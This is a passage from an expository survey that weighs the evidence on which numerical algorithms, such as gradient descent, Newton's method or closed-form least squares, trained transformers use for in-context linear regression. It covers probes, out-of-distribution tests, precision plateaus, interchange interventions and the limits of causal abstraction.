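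Vladymyrov and colleagues offer their theorem as a plausible explanation of what Fu and colleagues saw. In a later version of their paper, Fu and colleagues reply that the theorem supports their own claim, because GD++ gets its speed by implicitly approximating the inverse. Both groups are right, and they disagree partly about whether such a method should still be called gradient descent.

The rate also doesn't determine what the tokens hold. In the Newton design, the token for example i holds Mₖxᵢ, which approaches S⁻¹xᵢ. Under GD++, the transformed input approaches a multiple of S^(−1/2)xᵢ. If S has eigenvalue 4 in one direction and 1 in another, Newton's method shrinks the coordinate in the first direction fourfold relative to the second, while GD++ shrinks it only twofold. One could look for this difference in the tokens, but comparing predictions would not reveal it.

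Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025) add another candidate in *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*. They trained linear transformers to fill in missing blocks of matrices, extracted an update rule from the trained weights, and proved that this rule also converges at a second-order rate when it can use all the data at once. A measured rate of convergence therefore narrows the candidates to a family of algorithms, and choosing among them requires other evidence.

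### What the readout adds

A retrained readout affects the measurement. Fu and colleagues trained each one to minimize the error, so it gives the best prediction that any weighted sum of the token's entries can provide, whether or not the network ever computes that sum.

This can make a slow algorithm look fast. Suppose a network runs gradient descent and the query token keeps the predictions p₁ and p₂ from the first two steps. Suppose also that each step leaves half of the error in one direction and four fifths in another. After two steps, 25 per cent and 64 per cent of the error remain. But the combination

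10p₂ − 13p₁

is exactly the least squares prediction. If the same fractions held for every prompt, a retrained readout would learn this combination, and the network would seem to have finished after two steps.

In practice the fractions vary between prompts, so the gain is smaller, and conjugate gradient sets a limit to it. After any number of steps, no weighted sum of gradient-descent estimates fits the examples better than conjugate gradient does after the same number. The network's layers 3, 4 and 5 matched one, two and four steps of conjugate gradient, so up to that point a first-order method with about one step per layer could almost keep pace. Layer 7 matched at least 12 steps, which is more than the readout can explain. (The larger counts for conjugate gradient mean less. In exact arithmetic it finishes a problem with 20 coordinates in at most 20 steps, so any later change probably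 comes from rounding errors.)

Retraining readouts does not by itself make predictions improve steadily from layer to layer. As a control, Fu and colleagues applied the same procedure to a ten-layer LSTM, an older kind of network that reads its input one item at a time. A readout from its first layer predicted as well as the full network.

The other control comes from *Transformers Can Implement Preconditioned Richardson Iteration for In-Context Gaussian Kernel Regression* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026), which trained transformers to fit smooth curves instead of lines. The best predictor for this task is kernel ridge regression, which predicts a weighted sum of the query's similarities to the examples. The weights w solve (K + λI)w = y, where K is the matrix of similarities between examples, y contains the examples' target values, and λ sets the regularization strength. Linear readouts from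 successive layers came steadily closer to this solution. In untrained networks with random parameters, the weights induced by the readouts had almost no similarity to it at any depth.

### What the pairing adds

Because each layer is paired with its best-matching iteration, almost any algorithm that converges to least squares will have some iteration that matches well. At layer 9, the highest similarity of errors was 0.993 for Newton's method, 0.994 for conjugate gradient and 0.986 for gradient descent. For induced weights, gradient descent scored slightly higher than Newton's method from layer 6 onwards (0.973 against 0.968 at layer 7, for example). The case for a second-order method therefore depends on how quickly the number of the matching iteration grows with depth, because the similarities differ little between methods.

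Cosine similarity can mislead because it ignores length. A weight vector that has covered only half the distance to the solution counts as a perfect match if it points the right way. Similarity of errors can also mislead when a method has barely started. At layers 1 and 2, the network's errors had a similarity of about 0.95 with those of a single gradient step, but its induced weights had almost no similarity with the step's weights. This is probably because both methods still predicted values near zero. Each error is then roughly −y, so the two sets of errors agree even though the network has learned nothing about w.

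The match between a layer and a number of steps can also be imprecise. For layer 8, the similarity to gradient descent stays at 0.982 from 400 to 1,000 steps, so it is safer to claim that one layer corresponds to hundreds of steps as a trend than for any particular layer. The number of Newton iterations per layer also varies. In a network with one attention head per layer instead of eight, the matching number of iterations rose from 2 at layer 4 to about 16 at layer 10, or a little over two per layer.

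Yan and colleagues had the same difficulty with kernel regression. They compared their networks with five classical solvers and found that deeper layers generally matched later iterations. In the last layers, however, the similarity was nearly equal for all five solvers, as expected when solvers converge to the same solution.

They also designed a transformer that solves the problem by preconditioned Richardson iteration, which repeats

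w ← w + ηD⁻¹(y − (K + λI)w)

where D is a diagonal matrix containing the row sums of K. Softmax is useful here, because dividing each row of K by its sum is exactly what softmax attention does. The method converges at an ordinary first-order rate, with a number of layers that grows as log(1/ε). So for this task there is a first-order design and a trained network that improves with depth, but the layer comparison does not establish that the trained network uses the design.

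### Searching for intermediate quantities

Each layer's predictions show a network's progress but not which intermediate quantities it has computed. Akyürek and colleagues looked for these with probes, small models trained to recover a chosen quantity from a network's internal state. They froze a transformer trained on four-dimensional problems and tried to recover Xᵀy and the least squares weight vector, each calculated from the examples up to a given point.

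Akyürek and colleagues trained a separate probe for every layer and every number of examples. Each probe took a weighted average of the states at all positions, using learned weights that were the same for every prompt. It passed the average through either a linear layer or a two-layer neural network.

Xᵀy became recoverable around layer 7 and the weight vector w around layer 12. The probes read both mainly from the token for the most recent y. After four examples, which are enough to determine w, the probes drew about equally on all the later y tokens. The neural-network probes did better than the linear ones, so the network doesn't store these quantities as plainly as the designed transformers do.

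Probes can succeed by doing the calculation themselves, so Akyürek and colleagues checked for this. The probes did badly at the input layer, which is reassuring but unsurprising, since a probe that averages the tokens first cannot multiply each x by its own y. The researchers also trained a control transformer on prompts that all used the same rule, with every entry of w equal to 1, and probed it on prompts with random rules. The probes' errors were much higher than for the original network.

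The control shows that not every transformer trained on similar-looking data gives the same result. However, the control network could predict every y by adding up the coordinates of x, so it had no reason to process the earlier outputs. The control's failure shows that the original network retains more about the examples, as its task requires, but not how much of the final calculation the probe performs. By layer 12, the averaged state might contain Xᵀy and the ten distinct entries of S, and a probe with 512 hidden units could learn to do part of the inversion. The delay between layers 7 and 12 suggests that the transformer does at least some of the inversion itself.

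Even if the transformer does all of the computation itself, finding Xᵀy and the least squares vector in its layers favors no particular algorithm. Gradient descent, iterative Newton and ridge regression all use Xᵀy and end at or near the least squares vector. Distinguishing them would require looking for quantities they do not share, such as the second gradient-descent estimate or Newton's Mₖ. Akyürek and colleagues call their evidence preliminary.

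### Decodable and used

The successive estimates of gradient descent can be nearly indistinguishable to a linear probe. If S is close to a multiple of the identity matrix and each step halves the error, the first three estimates are about 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 times the least squares vector. A probe trained to find the third estimate would then succeed on a state that contained only the least squares vector, by multiplying it by 0.875. Since researchers train a new probe for each layer, they could appear to find the whole series in a network that never computed it. Prompts whose inputs vary much more in some directions than in others avoid this problem, because the estimates then point in different directions.

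Some decodable quantities are there because of the architecture. Vladymyrov and colleagues proved that in any linear transformer with one token per example, whatever its weights, each layer leaves the last entry of example i's token in the form

ayᵢ − w·xᵢ

and that of the query token in the form −w·x′, for some number a and vector w that depend on the prompt. Every such network, even an untrained one, therefore maintains an implicit weight vector at every layer. Finding one is not evidence that training produced a regression algorithm, though it would be informative if the vectors changed from layer to layer as an algorithm requires.

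The most basic limitation of probes is that they can recover a quantity that the network computes and keeps in the residual stream but that no later layer uses. If layer 12 stored the least squares vector in entries that all later layers multiply by zero, while the prediction came from residuals held in other entries, a probe would still recover the vector perfectly. To find out whether later layers use the vector, experimenters have to change it and see whether the prediction changes.

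## Evidence from unusual inputs and numerical precision

Experimenters can also test a network without looking inside it, by choosing prompts on which the candidate algorithms would give different answers, or on which an exact algorithm would still work. Many of these prompts are out-of-distribution, meaning that inputs like them never or very rarely appeared in training. Success on them is better evidence of a general procedure than success on ordinary prompts, because training did not directly reward it. Failure is harder to interpret, because some candidate algorithms also fail on unusual inputs.

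### Scaling the outputs and scaling the inputs

Least squares, ridge regression, gradient descent from zero, GD++ and iterative Newton all make predictions of the form

x′·PXᵀy

where the matrix P depends on the example inputs but not on the outputs. If all the example outputs become ten times as large, so does each of these predictions. This holds for any step size, any preconditioner and any number of steps, so a network that breaks the proportionality is not running any of these methods exactly.

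Scaling up the inputs can make gradient descent diverge while least squares stays correct. Suppose we double every input in the small prompt from the first section, including the query, and keep the rule w = (2, −1). The outputs then double too, and the right answer is 8. Least squares still gives 8, but gradient descent with η = 1 predicts 44, −144 and 652 after its first three steps, because the matrix S is now four times as large and every step overshoots. A network that fails on larger inputs might therefore be running gradient descent correctly.

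### Precision that stops improving with depth

In *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025) judged transformers by two standards from numerical analysis. A good solver should be accurate to the limit of the computer's arithmetic, and it should work on every kind of problem. In the 32-bit arithmetic they used, that limit is a mean squared error of about 10⁻¹⁴.

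They trained softmax transformers with up to 64 layers on noiseless problems with 20 examples and 5 coordinates. At first, each added layer improved accuracy more than a step of gradient descent does, as Fu and colleagues had found. The gains then shrank, and networks with 32 and 64 layers differed little. The deepest networks had an error of about 10⁻⁸, while gradient descent, run long enough, reaches an error almost a million times smaller.

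If a network took one exact gradient step per layer, its error would keep falling rather than level off like this. For inputs of this size, the best constant step size leaves roughly 80 per cent of the error in the slowest directions after each step. On a typical prompt, the squared error would fall to about 6 × 10⁻⁷ of its starting value after 32 steps and 4 × 10⁻¹³ after 64. Exact Newton iterations would converge even sooner. The plateau is therefore good evidence that the network runs neither method exactly.

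However, inexact steps would produce such a plateau. Suppose each layer halves the error in a weight but adds a new error of 0.00005. The error then settles at 0.0001, and its square at 10⁻⁸, no matter how many layers follow.

To find the source of the imprecision, Liu and colleagues trained transformers on three simpler operations that can be combined to build both gradient descent and Newton's method. Transformers with two layers could copy a vector from one token to another, or apply a fixed linear map, with an error of about 10⁻⁸. Multiplying pairs of numbers within a token was much harder, and even transformers with eight layers only reached an error of 10⁻⁶. Wider layers and more attention heads helped little.

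They also proved that a single softmax attention head cannot square every number exactly. The head returns a weighted average of values, each of which is a linear function of a token. Its output can therefore grow at most in proportion to the input, which is too slow to match a square.

The theorem covers one head in one layer, but by the same reasoning, adding heads, layers, layer normalization or ReLU feed-forward networks doesn't allow faster growth. Even the first gradient step multiplies three numbers from the prompt (an output, an input and the query), so no ordinary transformer of any depth can carry it out exactly on every input.

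A transformer can still come very close over a limited range. Take two one-dimensional examples with inputs x and −x and outputs y and −y. A softmax head with the scores βxx′ and −βxx′ returns

y·tanh(βxx′)

while a gradient step from zero with η = 1 predicts yxx′. With β = 0.1, and after division by 0.1, the head gives 0.997y where the gradient step gives y. Where the gradient step gives 10y, the head gives only 7.6y, and it can never exceed 10y.

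### Outputs larger than those in training

Liu and colleagues next tested a 12-layer transformer on larger outputs. They fixed the largest singular value of the input matrix X at 5 and the smallest at 1, and drew larger weight vectors than in training. Whether gradient descent converges depends only on the inputs, and a fixed number of gradient steps stayed about as precise as before. When the outputs became ten times as large, the transformer's mean squared error grew by a factor of 10⁸, compared with the factor of 100 expected from a method whose predictions scale with the outputs.

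Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, found a similar collapse on polynomials in one variable. They distinguish accuracy on the training distribution from distribution-independent in-context learning, which requires a model to predict every function of the given type accurately from any examples that determine it. Polynomial least squares meets the stricter standard. They trained 12-layer transformers on noiseless polynomials of degree 1 to 6, with inputs and coefficients drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and tested them with coefficients from the wider range −σ to σ.

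They also compared the transformer with kernel methods, because some researchers think that in-context learning works like one. They used kernel ridge regression and Nadaraya–Watson regression, a kernel smoother that takes a true weighted average. For straight lines, the mean squared errors were:

| σ | Transformer | Nadaraya–Watson | Kernel ridge, Gaussian | Kernel ridge, polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
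| 1 | 0.000009 | 0.023 | 0.002 | 0.000022 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.008 | 0.000094 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.022 | 0.00021 |
| 10 | 27 | 2.75 | 0.23 | 0.0023 |

The transformer was the most accurate method at σ = 1 and the least accurate at σ = 3. Naim and colleagues conclude that it was not running any of these kernel methods. From σ = 1 to σ = 10, the errors of the kernel methods grew by factors of 105 to 120, close to the 100 that proportional scaling implies, while the transformer's error grew by a factor of three million. This difference also rules out, as an exact description of the network over this range, every other method that scales with the outputs, including untested kernels and gradient descent with any number of steps.

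Multiplying the outputs in ordinary prompts by a constant made the predictions of least squares and kernel ridge regression grow in proportion, but the transformer's predictions grew more slowly.

Part of the reason is the layer normalization just before the final readout. It limits the size of the state from which the network reads its prediction, so the prediction has a fixed maximum. But a network that Naim and colleagues trained without this normalization was not accurate either. Its error at σ = 10 was 36, even higher than before.

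Another possible cause is in the attention layers. Moving the query outside the trained range, with the examples unchanged, concentrated the first layer's attention on very few tokens. With queries drawn from −9 to 9, attention was as concentrated as if it were spread evenly over 1.8 tokens. This would disrupt a gradient step, which has to add up contributions from all the examples. But flattening the attention, either after training or from the start, did not restore accuracy, so the concentration can't be the whole explanation.

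### Inputs from unfamiliar directions

Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, varied the directions of the inputs rather than the size of the numbers. They trained 12-layer transformers on prompts of 40 noiseless examples. Each input had 20 coordinates, but all the inputs came from a randomly chosen 10-dimensional subspace. They then tested the networks on new inputs from that subspace, from the 10 dimensions at right angles to it, and from the whole space.

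Least squares handles inputs from the training subspace, inputs orthogonal to it, and blends of the two. The transformer did well in the training subspace and badly on the orthogonal inputs. When Hill and colleagues blended the two, the error rose gradually with the orthogonal share. They also tested whether the transformer was discarding the orthogonal component and applying least squares to the rest, but its errors did not match that explanation either.

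Restricting the weight vectors instead of the inputs gave much the same result, as did using a training subspace for the weights with 5 or 15 dimensions instead of 10. Even on familiar prompts, least squares had an error several orders of magnitude lower than the transformer's once there were enough examples to determine the answer.

Hill and colleagues conclude that neither least squares nor gradient descent nor similar rules can explain how these networks generalize. The conclusion is sound for least squares, but whether it holds for gradient descent depends on the version. The experiment counts against plain gradient descent, which treats all directions alike. However, Ahn and colleagues showed that the best one-layer linear network uses a preconditioner fitted to the training inputs. If those inputs never leave a subspace, the training loss doesn't depend on what the preconditioner does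 outside it. A network that ran preconditioned gradient descent perfectly in the training subspace could therefore fail in the same way.

The network's first layer has a similar gap. It has to encode each input before later layers can use it, but nothing in the task determines how it should encode an input direction that never occurs in training. Later layers may therefore receive meaningless numbers even if they run an accurate algorithm.

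This may also explain why the transformers that Goddard and colleagues trained on a wide cap of weight vectors did well over the whole sphere. A cap contains some variation in every direction, whereas the subspaces in the experiments by Hill and colleagues leave some directions out entirely. Goddard and colleagues also found that networks trained only on weight vectors of length 1 worked on shorter ones, as long as the cap extended at least about 45 degrees from its center. These networks therefore generalized beyond their training rules, but they did not match exact least squares, because their error did not reach zero once there were enough examples to determine the rule.

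Hill and colleagues also looked in the residual stream for a sign that a prompt was unfamiliar. For each prompt, they took the states at all input tokens just before the final readout and calculated the main directions in which these states lay. On familiar prompts, two directions dominated and were almost the same every time. On orthogonal prompts, the states were spread over more directions, which changed from prompt to prompt.

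They called this pattern a spectral signature and used it to build a detector. From a sample of familiar prompts, they estimated a region that should contain 95 per cent of such prompts. The region contained 94 per cent of new familiar prompts but only 19 per cent of orthogonal ones. For a network trained on the whole space, the corresponding figures were 91 and 93 per cent, as expected if both kinds of prompt were familiar to it. Prompts with a stronger signature also tended to have lower errors.

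The signature helps identify prompts on which a network may fail, but it gives little evidence of how the network solves the others, because it is measured after the final layer. Any accurate solver has to produce final states that the same readout can turn into answers, so those states would probably share a few directions whatever the algorithm.

### What a failure can rule out

A transformer might take approximate gradient steps that are accurate only over the range of its training data. Failure outside that range therefore wouldn't show that it does something other than gradient descent within it. Similarly, a calculator with an eight-digit display fails on sums that need nine digits, even though it adds correctly when the sum is smaller.

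An experiment by Liu and colleagues bears directly on this possibility, because they trained some networks specifically to compute gradients. They used linear attention and BaseConv, two architectures that only add and multiply. BaseConv takes a weighted sum of the tokens over positions and multiplies it, entry by entry, by another linear function of the tokens. With hand-designed weights, a BaseConv network ran gradient descent to an error of about 10⁻¹³.

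Ordinary training did not find such weights. BaseConv networks trained directly on regression problems did no better than transformers, and the largest did 100 times worse than transformers with the same number of parameters. Softmax therefore does not fully explain the plateau near 10⁻⁸, and training can fail to find a precise algorithm even when the architecture can express it.

Liu and colleagues then trained three-layer networks on an easier task, which was to output the gradient of the squared error, given a set of examples and a starting weight vector. They traced the remaining imprecision mainly to noise in the training updates, each of which uses only a small batch of problems. To reduce the noise, they averaged successive updates and adjusted the learning rate according to how well the gradients from different batches agreed. With these changes, both architectures reached an error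 of about 10⁻¹³. When the researchers used the networks' outputs as the gradients at each step of ordinary gradient descent, both architectures solved regression problems to an error of about 10⁻¹². BaseConv networks could also learn up to four gradient steps at once, with an error of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰.

The gap between errors on familiar problems and on problems with larger outputs was 10,000 times smaller for BaseConv than for the transformer. Linear attention did about as badly as the transformer, and its iterations diverged once the weight vectors were more than four times their usual size. But linear attention had been trained only on exact gradients, and on ordinary problems it reproduced them almost to the limit of numerical precision. Its failure on larger outputs therefore does not rule out that it was computing gradients on ordinary problems.

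A small stray term could cause such a failure. Three layers of linear attention compute polynomials of degree up to 27. Suppose training leaves an unwanted term of degree nine in the outputs, and its size on ordinary problems is 0.0000003, too small to matter. If the outputs become four times as large, the term grows to about 0.08, and if ten times as large, to 300.

A transformer that fails on larger inputs could still be running gradient descent, because exact gradient descent can fail on them too. Hill and colleagues multiplied all the inputs in their prompts by factors from 0.5 to 10. The errors of least squares and ridge regression hardly changed, while those of transformers trained at a single scale grew rapidly as the inputs moved away from that scale. With 40 standard normal examples in 20 dimensions, the largest eigenvalue of S/n is usually a little under 3, so gradient descent with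 η = 0.5 converges. If the inputs are 1.5 times as large, the eigenvalue rises to about 6 and the same method diverges. The experiment therefore rules out exact least squares, but a network running gradient descent with a fixed step size would also have failed.

How a network fails can be more informative than whether it fails. With inputs ten times their usual size, 12 of these gradient steps would multiply the error in the worst direction by about 10²⁵. The predictions of the transformers that Naim and colleagues trained level off at fixed limits as the query grows, quite unlike those of gradient descent. By contrast, the one-layer linear network that von Oswald and colleagues examined lost accuracy on larger inputs just as the gradient step did, which is evidence for their claim.

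Training on a wider range also changes where networks fail. Naim and colleagues trained some networks on inputs and coefficients drawn from −10 to 10. For straight lines, this reduced the error from 27 to 0.49 at σ = 10 but raised it from 0.000009 to 0.13 at σ = 1. One would expect this trade-off if a network has to spread limited precision over its training range. It does not show that the network is approximating gradient descent in particular, since a network that approximated the answer without successive steps would probably show the same trade-off.

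The experiments show that the softmax transformers tested do not run least squares, gradient descent or Newton's method exactly on all inputs. Outside the networks' training range, none of these algorithms predicts what they do, even allowing for the ways the algorithms themselves fail there. The networks may still take approximate steps of some such algorithm on familiar prompts, or use a learned preconditioner that works only in familiar directions.

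These surviving claims are much less useful for prediction. If we know only that a transformer approximates gradient descent on familiar prompts, we can't work out what it will do on a new kind of problem, whereas we could if we knew that it ran gradient descent.

### Designing inputs that separate the candidates

A better test would use prompts within the training range on which the candidates still disagree. As shown earlier, ridge regression and two gradient steps nearly agree at some eigenvalues of S and differ greatly at others, so the test could use prompts for which S has eigenvalues where they differ greatly.

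Let the query x′ be an eigenvector of S with eigenvalue s, and let the outputs contain no noise. Each candidate then predicts a certain fraction of the right answer, and for fixed settings this fraction depends only on s. For ridge regression with λ = 1, ten gradient steps with a step size of 0.1 (including the factor 1/n), and four Newton iterations from 0.1S, the fractions are:

| s | Ridge regression | Gradient descent | Iterative Newton |
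|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.091 | 0.096 | 0.016 |
| 0.2 | 0.167 | 0.183 | 0.062 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.994 | 1.000 |

Doubling a small eigenvalue nearly doubles the fraction for ridge regression and gradient descent, but almost quadruples it for this version of Newton's method. At s = 4, the fraction is nearly 1 for gradient descent but only 0.8 for ridge regression. Together, the three rows distinguish all three methods without extreme inputs.

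In a real experiment, nobody would know the network's step sizes in advance, and each layer could have its own. The predictions still have to follow a restricted curve. With k gradient steps from zero, the fraction is

1 − (1 − η₁s)(1 − η₂s)…(1 − ηₖs)

which is a polynomial of degree k in s. Experimenters could fit the k step sizes at some eigenvalues and then predict the network's answers at others. If the constants had to change with every new set of prompts, the match would be worth little.

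The training data must cover the whole range of eigenvalues used in the test, in directions that change from prompt to prompt. Otherwise, a failure might again reflect unfamiliar inputs, or a preconditioner fitted to fixed directions. The network should also be too shallow to solve the problems completely, because every successful solver gives a fraction close to 1. Before fitting curves, the experimenters should check that the network's predictions scale with the outputs over the trained range.

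Experimenters would also need to train comparison networks of the same architecture to imitate each candidate algorithm, much as Liu and colleagues trained networks to output gradients. If the test can't distinguish these networks from one another, it can't identify the algorithm in the original network either. No choice of inputs can distinguish procedures that compute the same function, such as gradient descent on a weight vector and gradient descent on residuals. Experimenters have to examine or change the network's internal states to distinguish those.

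## Evidence from interventions and reverse engineering

Most of the evidence so far comes from comparing a network's outputs, weights or layer states with those of an algorithm. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) distinguishes such observational methods from interventions, in which experimenters change part of a network and see what happens. Unlike probes, interventions can show whether later layers use a quantity.

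The crudest intervention is ablation, which removes part of a model's computation, often by setting it to zero. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (2026) used it on language models whose prompts contained scores. Zeroing the states at the score tokens weakened the link between scores and output probabilities, especially in the late layers. So the models do use the scores there, but the result doesn't show how, since any method that uses scores would fail without them.

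Activation patching replaces an internal state with the state from another prompt. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), a language model completes a sentence about the location of the Colosseum with "Rome". Experimenters run it again, but at one layer and position they insert the state from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower. If the model now answers "Paris", the inserted state carried enough information to change the answer. This locates information but doesn't reveal the algorithm. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) repeats Heimersheim and Nanda's warning that patching shows a causal contribution under one particular setup, not a complete explanation.

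### Interchange interventions

To test whether a network runs a particular algorithm, experimenters use interchange interventions, which make matching changes to the network and the algorithm. They choose two prompts, a base and a source, and one of the algorithm's intermediate quantities, such as the first gradient-descent estimate w₁. They run the algorithm on the base prompt, but replace w₁ with its value from the source prompt. Then they run the network on the base prompt, and replace the activations where they think it holds w₁ with those from the source prompt. If the two outputs agree for every pair of prompts and every intermediate quantity, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

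In *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026), the requirement is that changing the network and then translating the result into the algorithm's terms should give the same result as translating first and then making the corresponding change in the algorithm. In tasks with a fixed set of answers, researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interventions for which the network's and the algorithm's outputs agree. For regression, the size of the disagreement would be more useful.

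If a base prompt has a single example, x = 1 and y = 1, and a query of 1, then S = 1, Xᵀy = 1, and the prediction equals the estimate of w. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.5 produces the estimates 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. For a source prompt with the same input and y = 3, the first estimate is 1.5. Replacing the first estimate in the base run with this value changes the next two to 1.25 and 1.125. A network that runs these three steps should change its prediction from 0.875 to 1.125. If it only stored a copy of w₁ that no later layer used, its prediction would stay at 0.875.

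In iterative Newton, by contrast, the inverse estimate M depends only on the inputs, which are the same in both prompts, so exchanging M₁ has no effect. Exchanging a written-out copy of the estimate w₁ = M₁Xᵀy also has no effect on later estimates, because the method computes each of them from M.

### Small changes that separate the solvers

Experimenters can also add a chosen amount to a quantity. Suppose Newton's method starts from M₀ = 0.5 on the base prompt, so that M₁ = 0.75. Adding 0.1 after the first step then has these effects:

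| Method | Quantity changed | Estimate after step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | Final change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | None | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 | |
| Gradient descent | w₁ | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.025 |
| Newton | None | 0.75 | 0.9375 | 0.9961 | |
| Newton | Written-out estimate | 0.85 | 0.9375 | 0.9961 | 0 |
| Newton | M₁ | 0.85 | 0.9775 | 0.9995 | 0.0034 |

Gradient descent halves the disturbance at each step, from 0.1 to 0.05 to 0.025. In Newton's method, the disturbance reduces the distance to the exact inverse from 0.25 to 0.15, and the next step squares that distance.

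In a real network, nobody would know the step size in advance, but comparing the effects of adding and subtracting the same amount can help distinguish the two methods. Adding 0.1 to w₁ raises the third gradient-descent estimate by 0.025, and subtracting 0.1 lowers it by the same amount. This symmetry holds for any step size. Subtracting 0.1 from M₁, however, lowers M₃ by 0.011, more than three times the effect of adding 0.1.

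Newton's method also shows why an intervention without effect can mislead. Raising M₁ by 0.5, to 1.25, changes its error from 0.25 to −0.25. The next step squares the error, so every later value is unchanged, even though the method depends entirely on M₁.

The result also depends on how the network stores its state. In the design of von Oswald and colleagues, the example token holds the remaining error and the query token in effect holds the current prediction, but no token holds w. After one step, the error and the prediction are both 0.5. Adding 0.1 to w₁ corresponds to lowering the error to 0.4 and raising the prediction to 0.6. Making both changes raises the final prediction by 0.025, as it should. Changing only the query token raises it by the full 0.1, because no later step corrects the change. Changing only the example token lowers it by 0.075.

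A network that runs gradient descent exactly can fail an intervention test if experimenters change only part of its state. Similarly, if changing a decoded weight vector has no effect, the network may be running Newton's method or gradient descent on the residuals.

### A closed-form solver in trained networks

In reverse engineering, researchers work from the trained weights and states toward a description of the procedure. Hagiwara's two papers on fitting a line to points are examples. The least squares prediction at a query u is

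ȳ + (C/V)(u − x̄)

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the example inputs and outputs, V is the variance of the inputs, and C is the covariance of inputs and outputs.

In Hagiwara's design, attention computes the averages and products, and layer normalization does the division by V. The first layer subtracts the averages from every x and y. In the second, one attention head computes C(x − x̄) and another computes V. Before normalization, the four entries of the layer's output for each token are roughly

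(V, a, −a, −V)

where a is a very small multiple of C(x − x̄). These entries average zero, and because a is so small, their standard deviation is almost exactly V/√2. Normalization therefore turns a into √2·a/V. With a = 0.001, the result is about 0.0007 if V is 2 and 0.00035 if V is 4, so doubling the variance halves it. The layer adds this output to the query token, where one entry then holds the whole prediction on a tiny scale and with the sign reversed. The final readout corrects both.

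*In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* looked for this design in ten trained networks. Training penalized large input and output weights so that unneeded ones would shrink and the important ones would be easier to see. In the network Hagiwara examined most closely, the readout relied mainly on one entry of the query token, as in the design. That entry had a correlation of −0.994 with the least squares prediction. When Hagiwara set all the other readout weights to zero, the network's output still nearly followed the least squares line. This ablation is good evidence that most of the prediction passes through the entry where the design puts it.

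The design let the query slightly distort the averages, which may be why the match was incomplete. Hagiwara removed this flaw in the second paper by masking the query. That paper's most accurate network, described in the first section, reproduced the formula's output, but its parts did not match the design. In the design, the query token supplies both the slope and the constant of the line. In the network, the query token supplied the slope, but much of the constant came from the example tokens. Both parts also contained terms that don't belong in the formula. One of these, ȳ/V, had a coefficient of 0.722 in one part and −0.720 in the other, so it almost cancelled in the sum.

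Hagiwara's conclusion that this network uses the closed-form solution is therefore reasonable if it covers only how the network divides, but too strong if it also covers what each token holds.

The conclusion also doesn't extend to every training run. As in the second paper, the layer normalization divisor tracked V closely in only two of the first paper's ten networks. The network with the smallest error, 0.00063, was not one of them. In that network, the reciprocal of the divisor had a correlation of 0.51 with the reciprocal of V, compared with 0.91 in the network examined in detail, whose error was 0.00072. Hagiwara acknowledges that the more accurate network may use another method.

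The setup also favored a closed-form solution, because the training target was the least squares prediction and two layers allow few gradient steps. The second paper suggests that larger networks might use gradient descent.

An interchange intervention would test the division more directly than a correlation does. In a prompt with C = 1 and V = 1, the line has slope 1. If experimenters replaced the second layer's divisors with those from a prompt with V = 2, a network that follows the closed form should predict with slope 0.5. Hagiwara did not run this test.

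### Many explanations for one small network

Even a perfect result on interchange interventions may not identify the algorithm. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the evidence from the standard tests fits only one explanation, a property called identifiability. It uses networks small enough to search exhaustively.

Méloux and colleagues first studied a network trained to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. One can compute XOR as "at least one, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These methods always give the same output but use different intermediate quantities. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. The researchers tested two candidate algorithms for XOR, and both aligned perfectly with the network. Even after removing redundant mappings, they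 found a total of 159 perfect mappings from the two algorithms onto the neurons.

They also searched in the other direction, looking first for sub-networks that could compute XOR alone. They found 85, and these had an average of more than 500 consistent interpretations each as a series of logic gates.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one such mapping. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but going beyond four gates did not noticeably reduce it further. In a bigger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers contained 3,209 sub-networks that each did the same job as those layers.

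It is unclear how far this carries over to regression. XOR has only four inputs, so there are 16 pairs of base and source, and apart from noise each intervention yields a single bit. In regression, each intervention yields a number, and experimenters can draw as many prompts as they like. An algorithm is much less likely to predict a change of 0.025 correctly by chance than to predict one bit correctly. On the other hand, a 12-layer transformer has far more places to look for w₁ than six neurons do, and candidates such as GD++ have adjustable constants.

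### Alignment maps that supply the algorithm

Networks often spread a quantity over many neurons. *Seeing is Believing* (2023) examined a small transformer trained to predict y = wx from a single example. Several neurons correlated with w, but no single neuron determined it. Exchanging neurons one at a time would therefore fail to find how the network represents w.

Researchers get around this with an alignment map, a reversible function that re-expresses the numbers in a layer in new coordinates. They swap some of the new coordinates between prompts, convert back, and let the network continue. In distributed alignment search, they train the map so that the swaps have the effects the algorithm predicts. They usually allow only rotations or similar linear maps.

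Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without such a limit, when any reversible map is allowed, every algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with every network that solves it. Passing the test would then not show which algorithm the network runs. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, as they are on a computer, and that the network has enough layers and neurons to match the algorithm's steps in order. It also assumes that each layer preserves all the information about the input and has some state that leads to each possible output.

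The proof adapts Putnam's argument about rocks to neural networks. Because a layer's state determines the whole input, a sufficiently complicated map can compute the algorithm's variable from that state. When experimenters exchange that variable, the map can convert the result into a state that makes the network produce the required output. In regression, such a map could run gradient descent itself, like the overly flexible decoder described earlier.

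Sutter and colleagues showed that training can find such maps. They used a task in which a language model reads about two people and must name the one who receives something. The algorithm they tested had one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appear. With a nonlinear map, the algorithm reached 100 per cent interchange intervention accuracy on language models with random weights, which cannot do the task.

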